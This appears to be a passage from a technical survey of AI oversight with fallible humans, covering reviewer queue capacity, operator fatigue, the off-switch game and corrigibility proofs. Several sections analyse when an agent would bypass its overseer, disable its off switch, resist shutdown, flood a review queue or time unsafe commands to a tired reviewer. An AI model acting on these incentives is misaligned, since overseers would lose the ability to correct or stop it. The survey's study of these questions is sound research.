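A safe default is an action that the system can take without help and that keeps it safe until the person responds. For the database agent, the default might be to hold each command until the engineer approves it. A slow answer then delays the work without causing data loss, as long as the proof evaluates her answer against the state at the moment the command runs. If a safe default always exists, the system needs prompt human help to get work done but not to stay safe.

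*On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) studies whether a controller can keep a system safe under every fixed delay. A system with a default that stays safe forever meets this condition. Deciding whether a system meets it is PSPACE-complete in general, so it is probably infeasible for large systems in the worst case.

Some systems have no safe default. An aircraft can't stop in midair to wait for an answer. If an intruder is copying files from a database, holding new commands doesn't stop the copying. In other cases the default is safe for one machine but not for many. Autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote help when unsure, the engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). In December 2025 a power outage darkened traffic signals across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the street. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted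 that some were blocking others.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that the company then told its fleet to pull over and park. Parking is a better default than stopping in a lane, but a car needs somewhere to park. The staff may have been as quick and accurate as ever, but too many requests arrived at once.

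### When reviewers fall behind

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models this kind of overload. Cases arrive at random, and an AI system gives each one a risk score. A controller either lets the AI decide the case or sends it to a queue for m human reviewers, who each handle μ cases per hour on average.

The AI's reliability drifts between several regimes, such as "normal" and "degraded", and the same risk score means a higher expected cost of error in a worse regime. A safety rule limits the expected cost of the AI's errors. In each regime, this determines a risk score above which a person must review the case. The mandatory workload, Λ, is the number of such cases per hour, averaged over the regimes according to how much time the AI spends in each. The capacity theorem has two halves:

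- If Λ < mμ, some policy obeys the safety rule and keeps the average queue finite. Sending exactly the mandatory cases to the reviewers is enough.
- If Λ > mμ, every policy either breaks the safety rule or lets the queue grow without limit.

The theorem doesn't cover the case where the two are equal.

Suppose three reviewers each handle 20 cases an hour, or 60 in total. They can keep up with 50 mandatory reviews an hour, but at 70 the backlog grows by 10 cases an hour and reaches about 80 after an eight-hour shift. No scheduling rule can fix this, so the company has to hire a fourth reviewer, accept fewer cases or relax the safety rule.

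Drift alone can push the same office over the limit. Say the safety rule requires 40 reviews an hour when the AI is normal and 90 when it is degraded. If the AI is degraded 20% of the time, reviewers must average 50 an hour. If it is degraded 60% of the time, they must average 70, even with the same caseload and review speed.

A finite queue can still be a long one. In the 20% case, the backlog grows by 30 cases an hour whenever the AI is degraded. After four hours about 120 cases are waiting, which is two hours of work for the whole team. Even without drift, waits become long well before the limit. The table uses standard queueing formulas for three reviewers, with random arrivals at a constant average rate and the exponential review times that Wang and Rachev assume:

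| Mandatory reviews per hour | Average wait before review | Share waiting over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 55 | 10 minutes | 24% |
| 58 | 28 minutes | 57% |
| 70 | grows without limit | approaches 100% |

The theorem treats the first three rows alike because it counts a queued case as safe however long it waits. This assumes that waiting is a safe default, which may be reasonable for a blocked payment but isn't for a patient whose scan shows a bleed. If cases become dangerous after 15 minutes, an office with 58 mandatory reviews an hour gets to most of them too late but still satisfies the theorem.

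The theorem also assumes that the controller always knows which regime the AI is in. If nobody notices that the AI has degraded, the extra cases never reach the reviewers, so the queue looks normal. Reviewers in the model never make mistakes or tire, a limitation that Wang and Rachev acknowledge.

The paper also derives the policy that minimizes the total cost of errors, reviews and delay. As the queue grows, this policy sends fewer cases to people and lets the AI decide more of them. In a simulation of content moderation, it cut severe errors from 41% with the best fixed threshold to 2.5%. But the policy doesn't have to obey the safety rule, so it may automate cases that the rule reserves for people. It would also be risky with an AI system that acts to avoid review, since the system could flood the queue with borderline cases and then face less scrutiny.

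### Operators who tire

A model can drop the assumption that people never change by making the person's condition part of the state. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) does this for a drone that photographs points on a road network. The drone does most of the flying, and a human operator steers the camera. An extended version of the paper appeared in 2016 as *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*.

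The operator model has three ingredients:

- Workload is low or high, with equal probability.
- Skill sets the chance of a good picture for a fresh operator, for instance 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high.
- Fatigue depends on a counter, k, of the tasks done so far. Once k reaches a threshold, both chances are multiplied by a discount factor, such as 0.7.

A discount of that size is plausible. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which people watching for rare signals began to respond less often after as little as three minutes. Their response rate eventually leveled off at 70–80% of its initial level.

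A single Markov decision process with around 60,000 states represents both the operator and the drone. A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events in such a model, finds the drone's best strategy. For one mission, the fastest plan took, on average, about 400 time units and entered restricted airspace 0.75 times. Avoiding that airspace entirely took at least 1,040 time units.

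The same method can bound a corrector's failures. Suppose an engineer's chance of catching an unsafe command follows the formula above. Averaged over workload, she misses 15% of unsafe commands when fresh and 40.5% when tired. A model checker that searches for the agent strategy most likely to cause a failure will find one that sends harmless commands until she is tired and unsafe ones afterwards. A proof based on her average error rate would not account for this strategy. The model checker can also test remedies, such as a break that resets k before it reaches the threshold.

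The drone's operator has an advantage over this engineer, who doesn't get another chance to stop an unsafe command after missing it. When a picture is bad, the operator notices and asks the drone to circle again, so errors in the model mostly cause delays.

Any such result depends on the accuracy of its probabilities. Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators, so they made up numbers that fit general trends in research on human performance. Their model can also omit exact probabilities for some of the operator's choices, such as which road the drone should follow. The operator then becomes a second player in a game, and the drone's plan has to work against the worst possible choices. The expected mission time rises sharply, to around 3,500 time units, if the operator never leaves the choice of road to the drone. As a compromise, they suggest specifying a range of probability distributions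 and proving the result for all of them.

They left response time to future work, but it matters in the braking example. Suppose the driver's mean reaction time is 1.5 seconds when fresh and 3 seconds when tired, and the driver is tired a quarter of the time. At 232 meters, the chance of braking too late is 0.1% when fresh and 3.2% when tired, or 0.87% overall. About 90% of the failures happen when the driver is tired. A single exponential distribution with the same overall mean would predict a failure rate of only 0.4%.

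More recent work tries to derive the human model instead of writing it by hand. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) starts from a simulated driver built on ACT-R, a psychological theory of perception, memory and action implemented as a program. A learning algorithm queries the driver and condenses its behavior into a machine with 13 states. A second program then searches for a controller that can always prevent a collision with the car ahead by giving the driver a hint or overriding the accelerator. The proof still depends on a model of the person, even though the automation is the corrector here.

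The resulting guarantee holds only if the driver behaves like the 13-state machine. That machine is deterministic, so it has no random lapses, and the researchers added its timing by hand. They plan to feed any failures found in simulation back to the learning algorithm, but did not do so in this study. They also note that existing methods for designing such controllers often assume the controller can observe the person's entire mental state. In practice, it must infer fatigue or inattention from weak signals such as gaze direction, so a strategy that depends on knowing exactly when the person is tired may be impossible to carry out.

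## The off-switch game when the human can choose wrongly

In most of the models so far, the AI system could not refuse a correction. A more capable agent might be able to, for example by disabling its off switch or running a command without asking for approval. An engineer who catches 95% of the unsafe commands she sees offers little protection if the agent has no reason to show them to her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has a reason to let a human correct it.

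### The game

Suppose the database agent is considering a command that would reorganize a table. The command is worth U to the engineer, and U may be negative. The agent has three options:

- Run the command at once, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the command and wait. The engineer then either lets it run, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

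The agent's objective is to maximize value for the engineer. She knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it.

The off-switch game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also known as an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has a reason to learn from what the human does and the human has a reason to teach. In the off-switch game, the human can teach only by pressing the switch or leaving it alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. This section keeps that assumption, so the human's mistakes come only from choosing wrongly.

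### A human who never errs

A perfectly rational engineer lets the command run when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). This is at least U, the value of running the command at once, and at least 0, the value of switching off. Because this holds for every possible U, waiting is also at least as good on average, whatever the agent believes. If the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

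The proof requires the engineer's choice to depend on U. If the off switch were triggered at random, independently of U, waiting would be worth some fraction of the average of U, and the agent could always do at least as well by running the command or switching off.

An agent that is certain of U is indifferent between waiting for a perfect engineer to decide and taking its best alternative. Any chance that she will choose wrongly makes waiting worse.

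### A human who is right with probability p

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, call a human p-rational if she picks the better of the two options with probability p and the worse one otherwise. Let A be the expected gain from good outcomes, meaning their probability times their average value. Let B be the expected loss from bad outcomes, written as a positive number. The agent's options are then worth

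- A − B for running the command at once,
- 0 for switching off, and
- pA − (1 − p)B for waiting.

Waiting is at least as good as running the command when pB ≥ (1 − p)A, or equivalently when p ≥ A/(A + B). Here pB is the harm that her correct stops avert, and (1 − p)A is the value lost to her needless stops. Similarly, waiting is at least as good as switching off when p ≥ B/(A + B), so waiting is the best option when p meets both conditions.

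These formulas follow the proof by Wängberg and colleagues. The last term of their printed theorem uses the probability of a right decision, but the proof uses the probability of a wrong one. A corollary has a related error and, read literally, implies that running the command is never better than waiting.

Suppose the command gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2. Then A = 8 and B = 6, and the threshold is 8/14 = 4/7, or about 57%. If the engineer is right 70% of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.8, compared with 2 for running the command at once. If she is right 55% of the time, waiting is worth 1.7, so the agent runs the command without asking.

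Now suppose the bad outcome has a probability of only 0.01. A rises to 9.9, B falls to 0.3, and the threshold rises to 9.9/10.2, or about 97%. The table covers more cases with the same gain and loss:

| Chance of the bad outcome | A | B | Lowest p at which waiting is best | What the agent does below that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 24 | 92% | Switches off |
| 40% | 6 | 12 | 67% | Switches off |
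| 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 50% | Either |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | 57% | Runs the command |
| 5% | 9.5 | 1.5 | 86% | Runs the command |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.3 | 97% | Runs the command |
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 0.03 | 99.7% | Runs the command |

Switching off is best only when B is larger than A and the engineer is too unreliable to consult. In that case, her unreliability means she loses some useful work, but it doesn't expose her to harm.

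The threshold never falls below 50%, so an engineer who decides by tossing a coin never gives the agent a positive reason to wait. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, prove the same for an agent that defends a computer network against an adversary and can ask a human for advice. They also find that when two agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, an agent may consult the human more as the human becomes less rational.

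### Why a more confident agent needs a more reliable human

If an engineer reviews 1,000 commands that each have a 1% chance of causing harm, and she is right 95% of the time, consulting her lowers total utility by 210 on average. About 990 of the commands are good, and she wrongly stops 49.5 of them, losing 10 units of utility each time, or 495 in total. About ten are harmful, and she stops 9.5 of them, preventing a loss of 30 each time, or 285 in total. Her mistakes outweigh the harm she prevents because so few of the commands are harmful.

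The agent stops asking the human, who is better off on average if the agent's estimates are right. But the number of harmful commands that take effect rises from 0.5 to 10 per thousand. This is an improvement in the game, where gains can offset losses, but it is twenty times worse by the measure used in a safety proof that bounds the probability of harm.

A single p also doesn't show which of her errors matters more. If she stops a fraction k of the bad commands and a fraction f of the good ones, waiting beats running the command when kB > fA. With A = 9.9 and B = 0.3, waiting is worse if she stops more than about 3% of the good commands, even if she catches every bad one. Many safety proofs allow the corrector any number of needless stops, but in this game needless stops are the agent's main reason to bypass her.

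### Errors that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which the human is noisily rational. She lets the command run with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β close to 0 she is perfectly rational, and at very large β she chooses at random. With β = 10, she approves a command worth +10 about 73% of the time and one worth −30 about 5% of the time. She errs mostly when little is at stake.

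If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

π′ is the slope of π and measures how strongly her choice responds to the value of the command. C is the event that she overrules what the agent would have done on its own. The formula comes from a standard identity for normal variables, E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π′(U)]. The left side is the value of waiting, and subtracting the larger of μ and 0 gives Δ.

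With β = 10 and a belief with mean 2 and standard deviation 16, as in the example with a 20% chance of harm, the first term is about 4.4 and the second about 0.9. Waiting is therefore better by roughly 3.4. If the agent becomes more certain and the standard deviation falls to 2, the first term shrinks to 0.1 while the second barely changes, so the agent runs the command without asking.

Wängberg and colleagues object that normal beliefs and this error curve are often unrealistic. Their own result requires that the chance of missing a bad command not depend on how bad it is, although they present it as covering any belief and any pattern of error. Suppose half of the bad commands cause a loss of 10 and half cause a loss of 50, and the engineer misses 10% of them overall. Their formula gives an expected loss of 3 per bad command. The true figure is 1 if she misses only commands with the smaller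 loss and 5 if she misses only those with the larger loss.

Under noisy rationality, the human mostly fails to stop harmful actions when the harm is small. This is plausible when the human can see how large the harm is, but deleting a backup that nobody will need until next month can look harmless and do great damage. Noisy rationality is therefore an optimistic assumption for a safety proof.

### Indecision and competing aims

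A p-rational human who errs picks the option she likes least, as if she wanted to minimize her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive. In their version, the human first tells the AI which options she prefers in a series of comparisons, and the AI learns her utility from the answers. It then either adopts a new option, keeps the status quo or defers to her. They analyze three kinds of human:

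- One whose judgement of each option includes random noise, so that she confuses options of similar value.
- One who cannot tell two options apart when their values differ by less than a fixed amount, and who says so.
- One with several competing aims, such as saving money and keeping customers happy, so that neither option may be better overall.

Deferring to a rational human is never a mistake in any of the three versions. With an error-prone human, an AI that is certain about her utility has no reason to defer, though in the second version deferring does no harm when the options differ enough for her to tell which is better. Uncertainty about her utility is therefore necessary for the AI to have a reason to defer to an error-prone human, but it isn't sufficient, because the AI may still judge her too unreliable.

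In 1,000 simulations, an AI learned from 30 noisy comparisons. When it kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility, it never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty all deferred in some cases and made broadly similar decisions, even though two of them were approximations.

Some apparent errors may come from forcing people to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who must choose between two options she finds incomparable. She may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and an AI that assumes she always has a preference will mistake this for irrationality. Training from human feedback usually forces such choices, so an agent could underestimate p for a competent overseer and bypass her. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this.

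### More rounds and costly questions

The proof for a perfect human is also fragile for reasons other than human error. Suppose the agent will work for the engineer for 50 nights and knows two ways to tidy the database. Each is equally likely to gain her 1 a night or cost her 1 a night, independently of the other. On the first night the agent proposes one method, and she presses the off switch. The agent learns only that this method is bad. If it stays on and proposes the other method, it has an even chance of earning her 1 a night for the remaining 49 nights. That is worth 24.5 on average, compared with nothing if it shuts down, so an agent that maximizes her utility ignores the command.

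Giving the human a third answer, "not this, but stay on", solves the problem if she is rational. She would use it whenever the other method was good, so if she presses the switch, the agent can infer that neither method is worth running. But if the agent thinks she may have pressed the wrong button, it again has a reason to stay on and check.

This kind of disobedience is arguably fairly mild, because the agent abandons the plan the human rejected and asks about another, which avoids the immediate harm. Strict obedience also has drawbacks, since an assistant that asked permission before every trivial step would be almost useless. These points are reasonable, but they are not a proof, and nobody has yet shown how far an agent can depart from strict obedience before the harm stops being mild.

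Asking also takes the engineer's time. When the chance of harm is 1%, consulting a perfect engineer improves the expected outcome by only 0.3 per command, so the agent will stop asking if the burden of a question on her outweighs that gain. Benavoli and colleagues show that when the AI is penalized for sending messages, an AI that is certain of the human's utility never defers, even if the human is perfectly rational. They conclude that someone who values the off switch should not impose this penalty. But the engineer's time is limited, and an agent that ignores the time its questions take could overload its reviewers.

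Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation. In their game, the agent can learn about U only from the engineer's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn about U from them, and then decide for itself.

### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives orders that a robot may follow or ignore. The robot assumes that the human is noisily rational and estimates her preferences from all her orders so far. The paper proves that the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her. The more error-prone she is, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, but the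 more slowly it learns from her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the case for letting an AI overrule people with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it has a good idea of what it should do and the child has little idea of when to stop it.

The benefit depends on the robot having an accurate model of the human. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when parts of the model are wrong:

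- **The error rate.** A robot that picks the preferences under which her orders are most probable acts the same even if it has the wrong β. Only the ratio of her preferences to β affects those probabilities, so a wrong β rescales the estimate without changing which action comes out best. The theoretically optimal robot, which also relies on prior beliefs, doesn't have this protection.
- **What she cares about.** If the model leaves out something that matters to her, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. If it includes irrelevant features, the robot is more obedient than necessary at first but eventually does as well as it would have without them.

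They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and fits its model to each one separately. A model with the right features should nearly always be able to explain a single order, so if the robot's model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

### When the agent's own model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in the AI's beliefs about what the human values can make it ignore her orders. In the example, a risky action gains 2 or loses 50 with equal probability, and a safe one gains 1. The human knows which outcome the risky action will have. The AI has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that it doesn't know about, which turns the loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54. In 5% of cases, the error is present and the risky action would lose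 50, so the AI takes that action whatever she orders. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value, and the gains in the other cases are too small to offset this.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI prefers its imaginary gain of 54 to shutting down. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey the command, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9. But the loss returns if the AI can avoid the situations in which the command works. Human error contributes to this because the AI expects a little randomness in the human's orders. It can't rely on her not to give the command, so it has a reason to avoid those situations.

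The test for missing features can also fail. Carey points out that if the AI's model treats a good action and a harmful one as the same action, the AI will predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the harmful action.

Even a perfect human may be unable to correct an agent that misreads her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks, two of which are already in place. The first shape needs the next two blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape, but the robot is more than two-thirds sure that she wants the second. Whether she puts her block at the side or on top, the robot puts the next one in the other position, which produces the wrong shape.

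The robot makes this mistake because it assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. Her block at the side fits both shapes, so it is only weak evidence for the first. If the robot was 80% sure of the second shape before she moved, it is still 67% sure afterwards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. Given how the robot responds, someone who wanted the second shape would do better to start on top, so a block at the side now identifies the first. They prove that this resolves the robot's uncertainty in one step for a class of games in which each goal has its own signal and signaling does not reduce the reward. Their proof assumes a fully rational human, so an accidental move could mislead the robot badly.

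### Whether to override an error-prone human

In the earlier example, the engineer is right 95% of the time and the agent puts the chance of harm at 1%. If that estimate is correct, running the commands without asking gains her 0.21 per command. If the true chance of harm is 20%, each command is worth 2 when the agent runs it without asking and 7.3 when it waits. Not asking then loses her 5.3 per command, about 25 times what she gains when the agent's estimate is correct.

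On these figures, waiting is better if there is more than about a 4% chance that the true risk is 20%. An agent that took this possibility into account would raise its estimate of the risk and choose to wait. So the off-switch game protects the engineer from an agent with the right amount of doubt, but not from an overconfident one, which is especially likely to need correcting. In Carey's example, the agent gives no weight to the possibility that its reward function is wrong.

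Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize the problem and advise designers to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, since too little uncertainty makes the agent hard to correct and too much makes it ineffective. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being free of serious errors. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in an agent with no incentive to remove or evade it.

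If the agent always waited for this engineer, she would lose only 0.21 per command when its estimate is right, a small loss in exchange for protection when the estimate is wrong. With an overseer who is right half the time, waiting would halve the value of the commands if the chance of harm were 1%, and would still be worse than not asking if it were 20%. Building an agent to defer whatever p is can therefore be sensible, but only if its designers have good evidence that the overseer is reliable.

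## Corrigibility proofs and the assumption of a vigilant human

In the off-switch game, an agent defers only while it expects deferring to help the human. Corrigibility researchers want an agent that accepts correction even when it sees no benefit in it. Suppose they succeed, and the database agent submits every command to the engineer and stops whenever she tells it to. If she approves a command that overcharges every customer, the customers lose money even though the agent has behaved exactly as designed. A proof that an agent accepts correction therefore shows that people end up better off only when combined with an assumption about the human.

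### What corrigibility asks of the agent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have written a utility function, U_N, as a first attempt at their goals, and they don't trust it. They want to combine it with a reward for shutting down so that the resulting function, U, meets five conditions:

1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
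2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

All five conditions concern the agent. The model represents the programmers only as a probability that the button is down after each action the agent might take, so it applies equally to programmers who press the button at random and those who press it wisely.

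The conditions are hard to meet together. An agent that values shutdown less than continuing will use resources to prevent a button press, and one that values it more will use resources to cause one. Soares and colleagues try adding a correction term that makes shutdown and continuing equally attractive. The resulting agent shuts down on command, but it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines it builds respond to the button.

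The agent also plans as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Because the agent assumes no press, it counts on heads and values this plan at 10.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) constructs a safety layer and proves that it meets all five conditions, provided the environment contains no forces hostile enough to break it. In the paper's example, an agent runs a car factory and earns more from petrol cars than from electric ones until people press a button to stop petrol car production. With the layer, the agent has no incentive to delay the press, and it switches to electric cars afterwards. It would also switch if people pressed the button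 by mistake.

### Interruptions that need not be wise

Learning agents raise a related problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A robot that treats these interruptions as part of the task may learn to stay indoors.

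An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property because it values each action on the assumption that the agent will choose the best action next. Sarsa, a close relative, lacks the property because it uses the action that the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible.

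Their definition covers every rule for when to interrupt and every policy for what the agent does while interrupted. So an operator who interrupts the robot only when it is working well, and then steers it into a wall, meets the theorem's conditions. The paper does assume that the operator has written a correct reward function, an assumption Soares and colleagues distrust.

The proof also requires the agent to ignore some interruptions while it learns, because otherwise it might never explore the situations where people always intervene. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the agent ignores an interruption at step t with probability 1/log t, which is still 7% after a million steps. A smaller numerator lowers this probability, but the agent then explores those situations less.

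### From obedience to benefit

Carey and Everitt connect shutdown behavior to human welfare. In their model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent responds. They set a neutral outcome for the human at zero and define three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1, including any agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on what she knows, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than shutting it down.
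- Caution: shutting the system down has an expected utility of at least zero.

Caution rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. If the database agent encrypted the company's only copy of its records and kept the key, a vigilant engineer might never ask it to stop.

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that the human's expected utility from such an agent is at least zero. To see why, let i be everything the human knows when she decides. Let V(i) be the expected utility if the agent continues and S(i) the expected utility if it shuts down.

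If V(i) is less than S(i), she requests shutdown, which is the step that uses vigilance. By obedience the system shuts down, so she gets S(i). If V(i) is at least S(i), she gets V(i) by letting the agent continue or S(i) by stopping it, so she gets at least S(i) either way. Averaging over everything she might know, she does at least as well as if the system always shut down, which by caution gives her at least zero on average.

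Without vigilance, she might let the agent continue when V(i) is far below S(i), and nothing else in the proof limits the damage.

Even if the human is vigilant, the theorem doesn't bound the probability of harm. The previous section's command with a 20% chance of harm was worth 2 on average, so an engineer who can't tell how it will turn out can approve it and still count as vigilant.

Carey and Everitt also explain why they don't allow occasional lapses in vigilance. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if people would still do at least as well as under shutdown however their values changed, as long as the change didn't make them less vigilant. For any lapse, however rare, they construct values under which it does arbitrarily great harm.

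They describe the requirement as strict and expect some existing methods not to meet it. An algorithm that enforced vigilance directly would require the human's utility function, and designers who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximize it.

### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds deference into the agent's goals. In a one-round version of the off-switch game where the agent can also send the human a message, it has five utilities:

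1. Deference is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it runs the command or switches itself off.
2. Switch access is negative if the agent changes the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact is between −1 and 0, and falls as the agent changes how well it could pursue a range of other goals.
5. Task utility is the value of the outcome to the human, between −B and B.

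The agent maximizes a weighted sum. Suppose B is 1 and the weights, in order, are 20, 11, 10, 8 and 1. An agent that waits gets at least 20 − 10 − 8 − 1 = 1, even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and achieves the worst result. An agent that doesn't wait gets at most −20 + 10 + 1 = −9. So it always waits. Similar comparisons show that it always tells the truth and avoids needless impact. Nayebi's Theorem 1 proves this for any weights with large enough gaps between them.

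The argument for waiting holds however the human decides, because even the worst decision can't outweigh the reward for deference. As Nayebi points out, the theorem covers any p-rational human. It holds even at p = 0, for an engineer who approves every harmful command and stops every good one. In the off-switch game, the agent in the 20% example bypassed the engineer if she was right less than 57% of the time. The agent in this theorem has no such threshold, because it values waiting for its own sake.

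Two other parts of the theorem are weaker than they look. The paper counts any state that follows a shutdown order as "agent-off", so a broken switch counts as a working one and the utility for switch access is always zero. The low-impact part assumes that the agent can always find a truthful message that keeps the penalty at zero, but there may be no such message if the human approves everything and every command has lasting effects. Neither problem affects the proof that the agent waits.

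### Whose failures the theorem counts

A real agent would have to learn these utilities and would plan imperfectly. Nayebi's Theorem 2 bounds the probability that such an agent fails to wait, tells a lie or has a nonzero impact. The bound is C × ε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned utility.

C depends on the margin by which good behavior outscores the alternative in each comparison. With the weights above, the margin is 10 for both waiting and truthfulness. For low impact, it is 2 if the smallest nonzero penalty is 0.5. C is the sum of the reciprocals of these margins, 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/2 = 0.7, so an ε of 0.01 gives a failure probability of at most 0.7%.

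This total excludes human mistakes. If the agent truthfully proposes to overcharge every customer and the engineer approves, this does not count as a failure under the theorem unless the impact measure happens to detect the change.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. In one example, running the command is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent is corrigible, but the result is −2. Neither caution nor vigilance holds here, but if shutdown is worth zero instead, only vigilance fails and the result is the same. In the other example, a command always does a little good, and the agent disables the switch and runs it, so people benefit even though they can't correct the agent.

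Proposition 3 restores the link by assuming vigilance and caution and applying Carey and Everitt's theorem. Nayebi calls the vigilance assumption mild, which is hard to reconcile with Carey and Everitt's description of it as strict.

The imperfect agent's expected benefit is at least g − (B + g) × Pr(failure), where g is the average task utility when the agent doesn't fail. The vigilance assumption is that g is at least zero. If g is 0.1 and B is 1, a failure probability of 0.7% leaves an expected benefit of at least 0.092. But if the engineer's mistakes lower g to −0.05, the expected benefit is negative even if the agent never fails.

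Nayebi extends these results to many rounds, but only under very demanding conditions. Each of the three winning margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. The margin for low impact is always smaller than its own weight, and three of the other weights are larger than that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, so the agent must heavily discount everything after the current round. The benefit bound also requires g, now the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure, to be at least B. Since B is the most that a round can yield, every such round would have to yield that maximum, and even then the bound holds only if there is no learning or planning error.

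### Relaxing vigilance

Suppose a fraction q of the agent's commands are harmful. A good command gains G, a harmful one loses L, and shutdown is worth zero. The agent always waits. The engineer can see which commands are harmful but sometimes chooses wrongly. She misses a harmful command with probability v and needlessly stops a good one with probability w. The expected benefit per command is

(1 − q)(1 − w)G − qvL.

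Vigilance means that v = 0, and the benefit is then never negative, whatever w is. If v is positive, the benefit turns negative when v exceeds (1 − w)(1 − q)G/(qL). The table gives this limit for a gain of 10 and a needless-shutdown rate of 10%:

| Share of commands that are harmful | Highest tolerable miss rate, loss of 30 | Highest tolerable miss rate, loss of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Any | 5.7% |
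| 20% | Any | 1.2% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 0.075% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.003% |

In the cells marked "any", the engineer could approve every harmful command and people would still gain on average. But if every command is harmful, the benefit is −vL, which is negative for any miss rate above zero. A guarantee that tolerates human error therefore needs a limit on how often the agent proposes harm and how bad that harm can be.

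The engineer in the first section failed to correct 16.2% of unsafe commands. If she also stops 10% of the good ones, the benefit turns negative once about 65% of commands are harmful when the loss is 30, or once 1.8% are harmful when the loss is 3,000.

Needless shutdowns are harmless in this calculation only because shutdown has a value of zero. Suppose instead that each shutdown has a value of −2, 90% of commands are harmful and the engineer stops every harmful one. With w at 10%, the expected benefit is 0.1 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2) − 0.9 × 2 = −0.92. She is right to stop the harmful commands, since each would have had a value of −30, but people would have been better off without the agent. The caution condition excludes this case.

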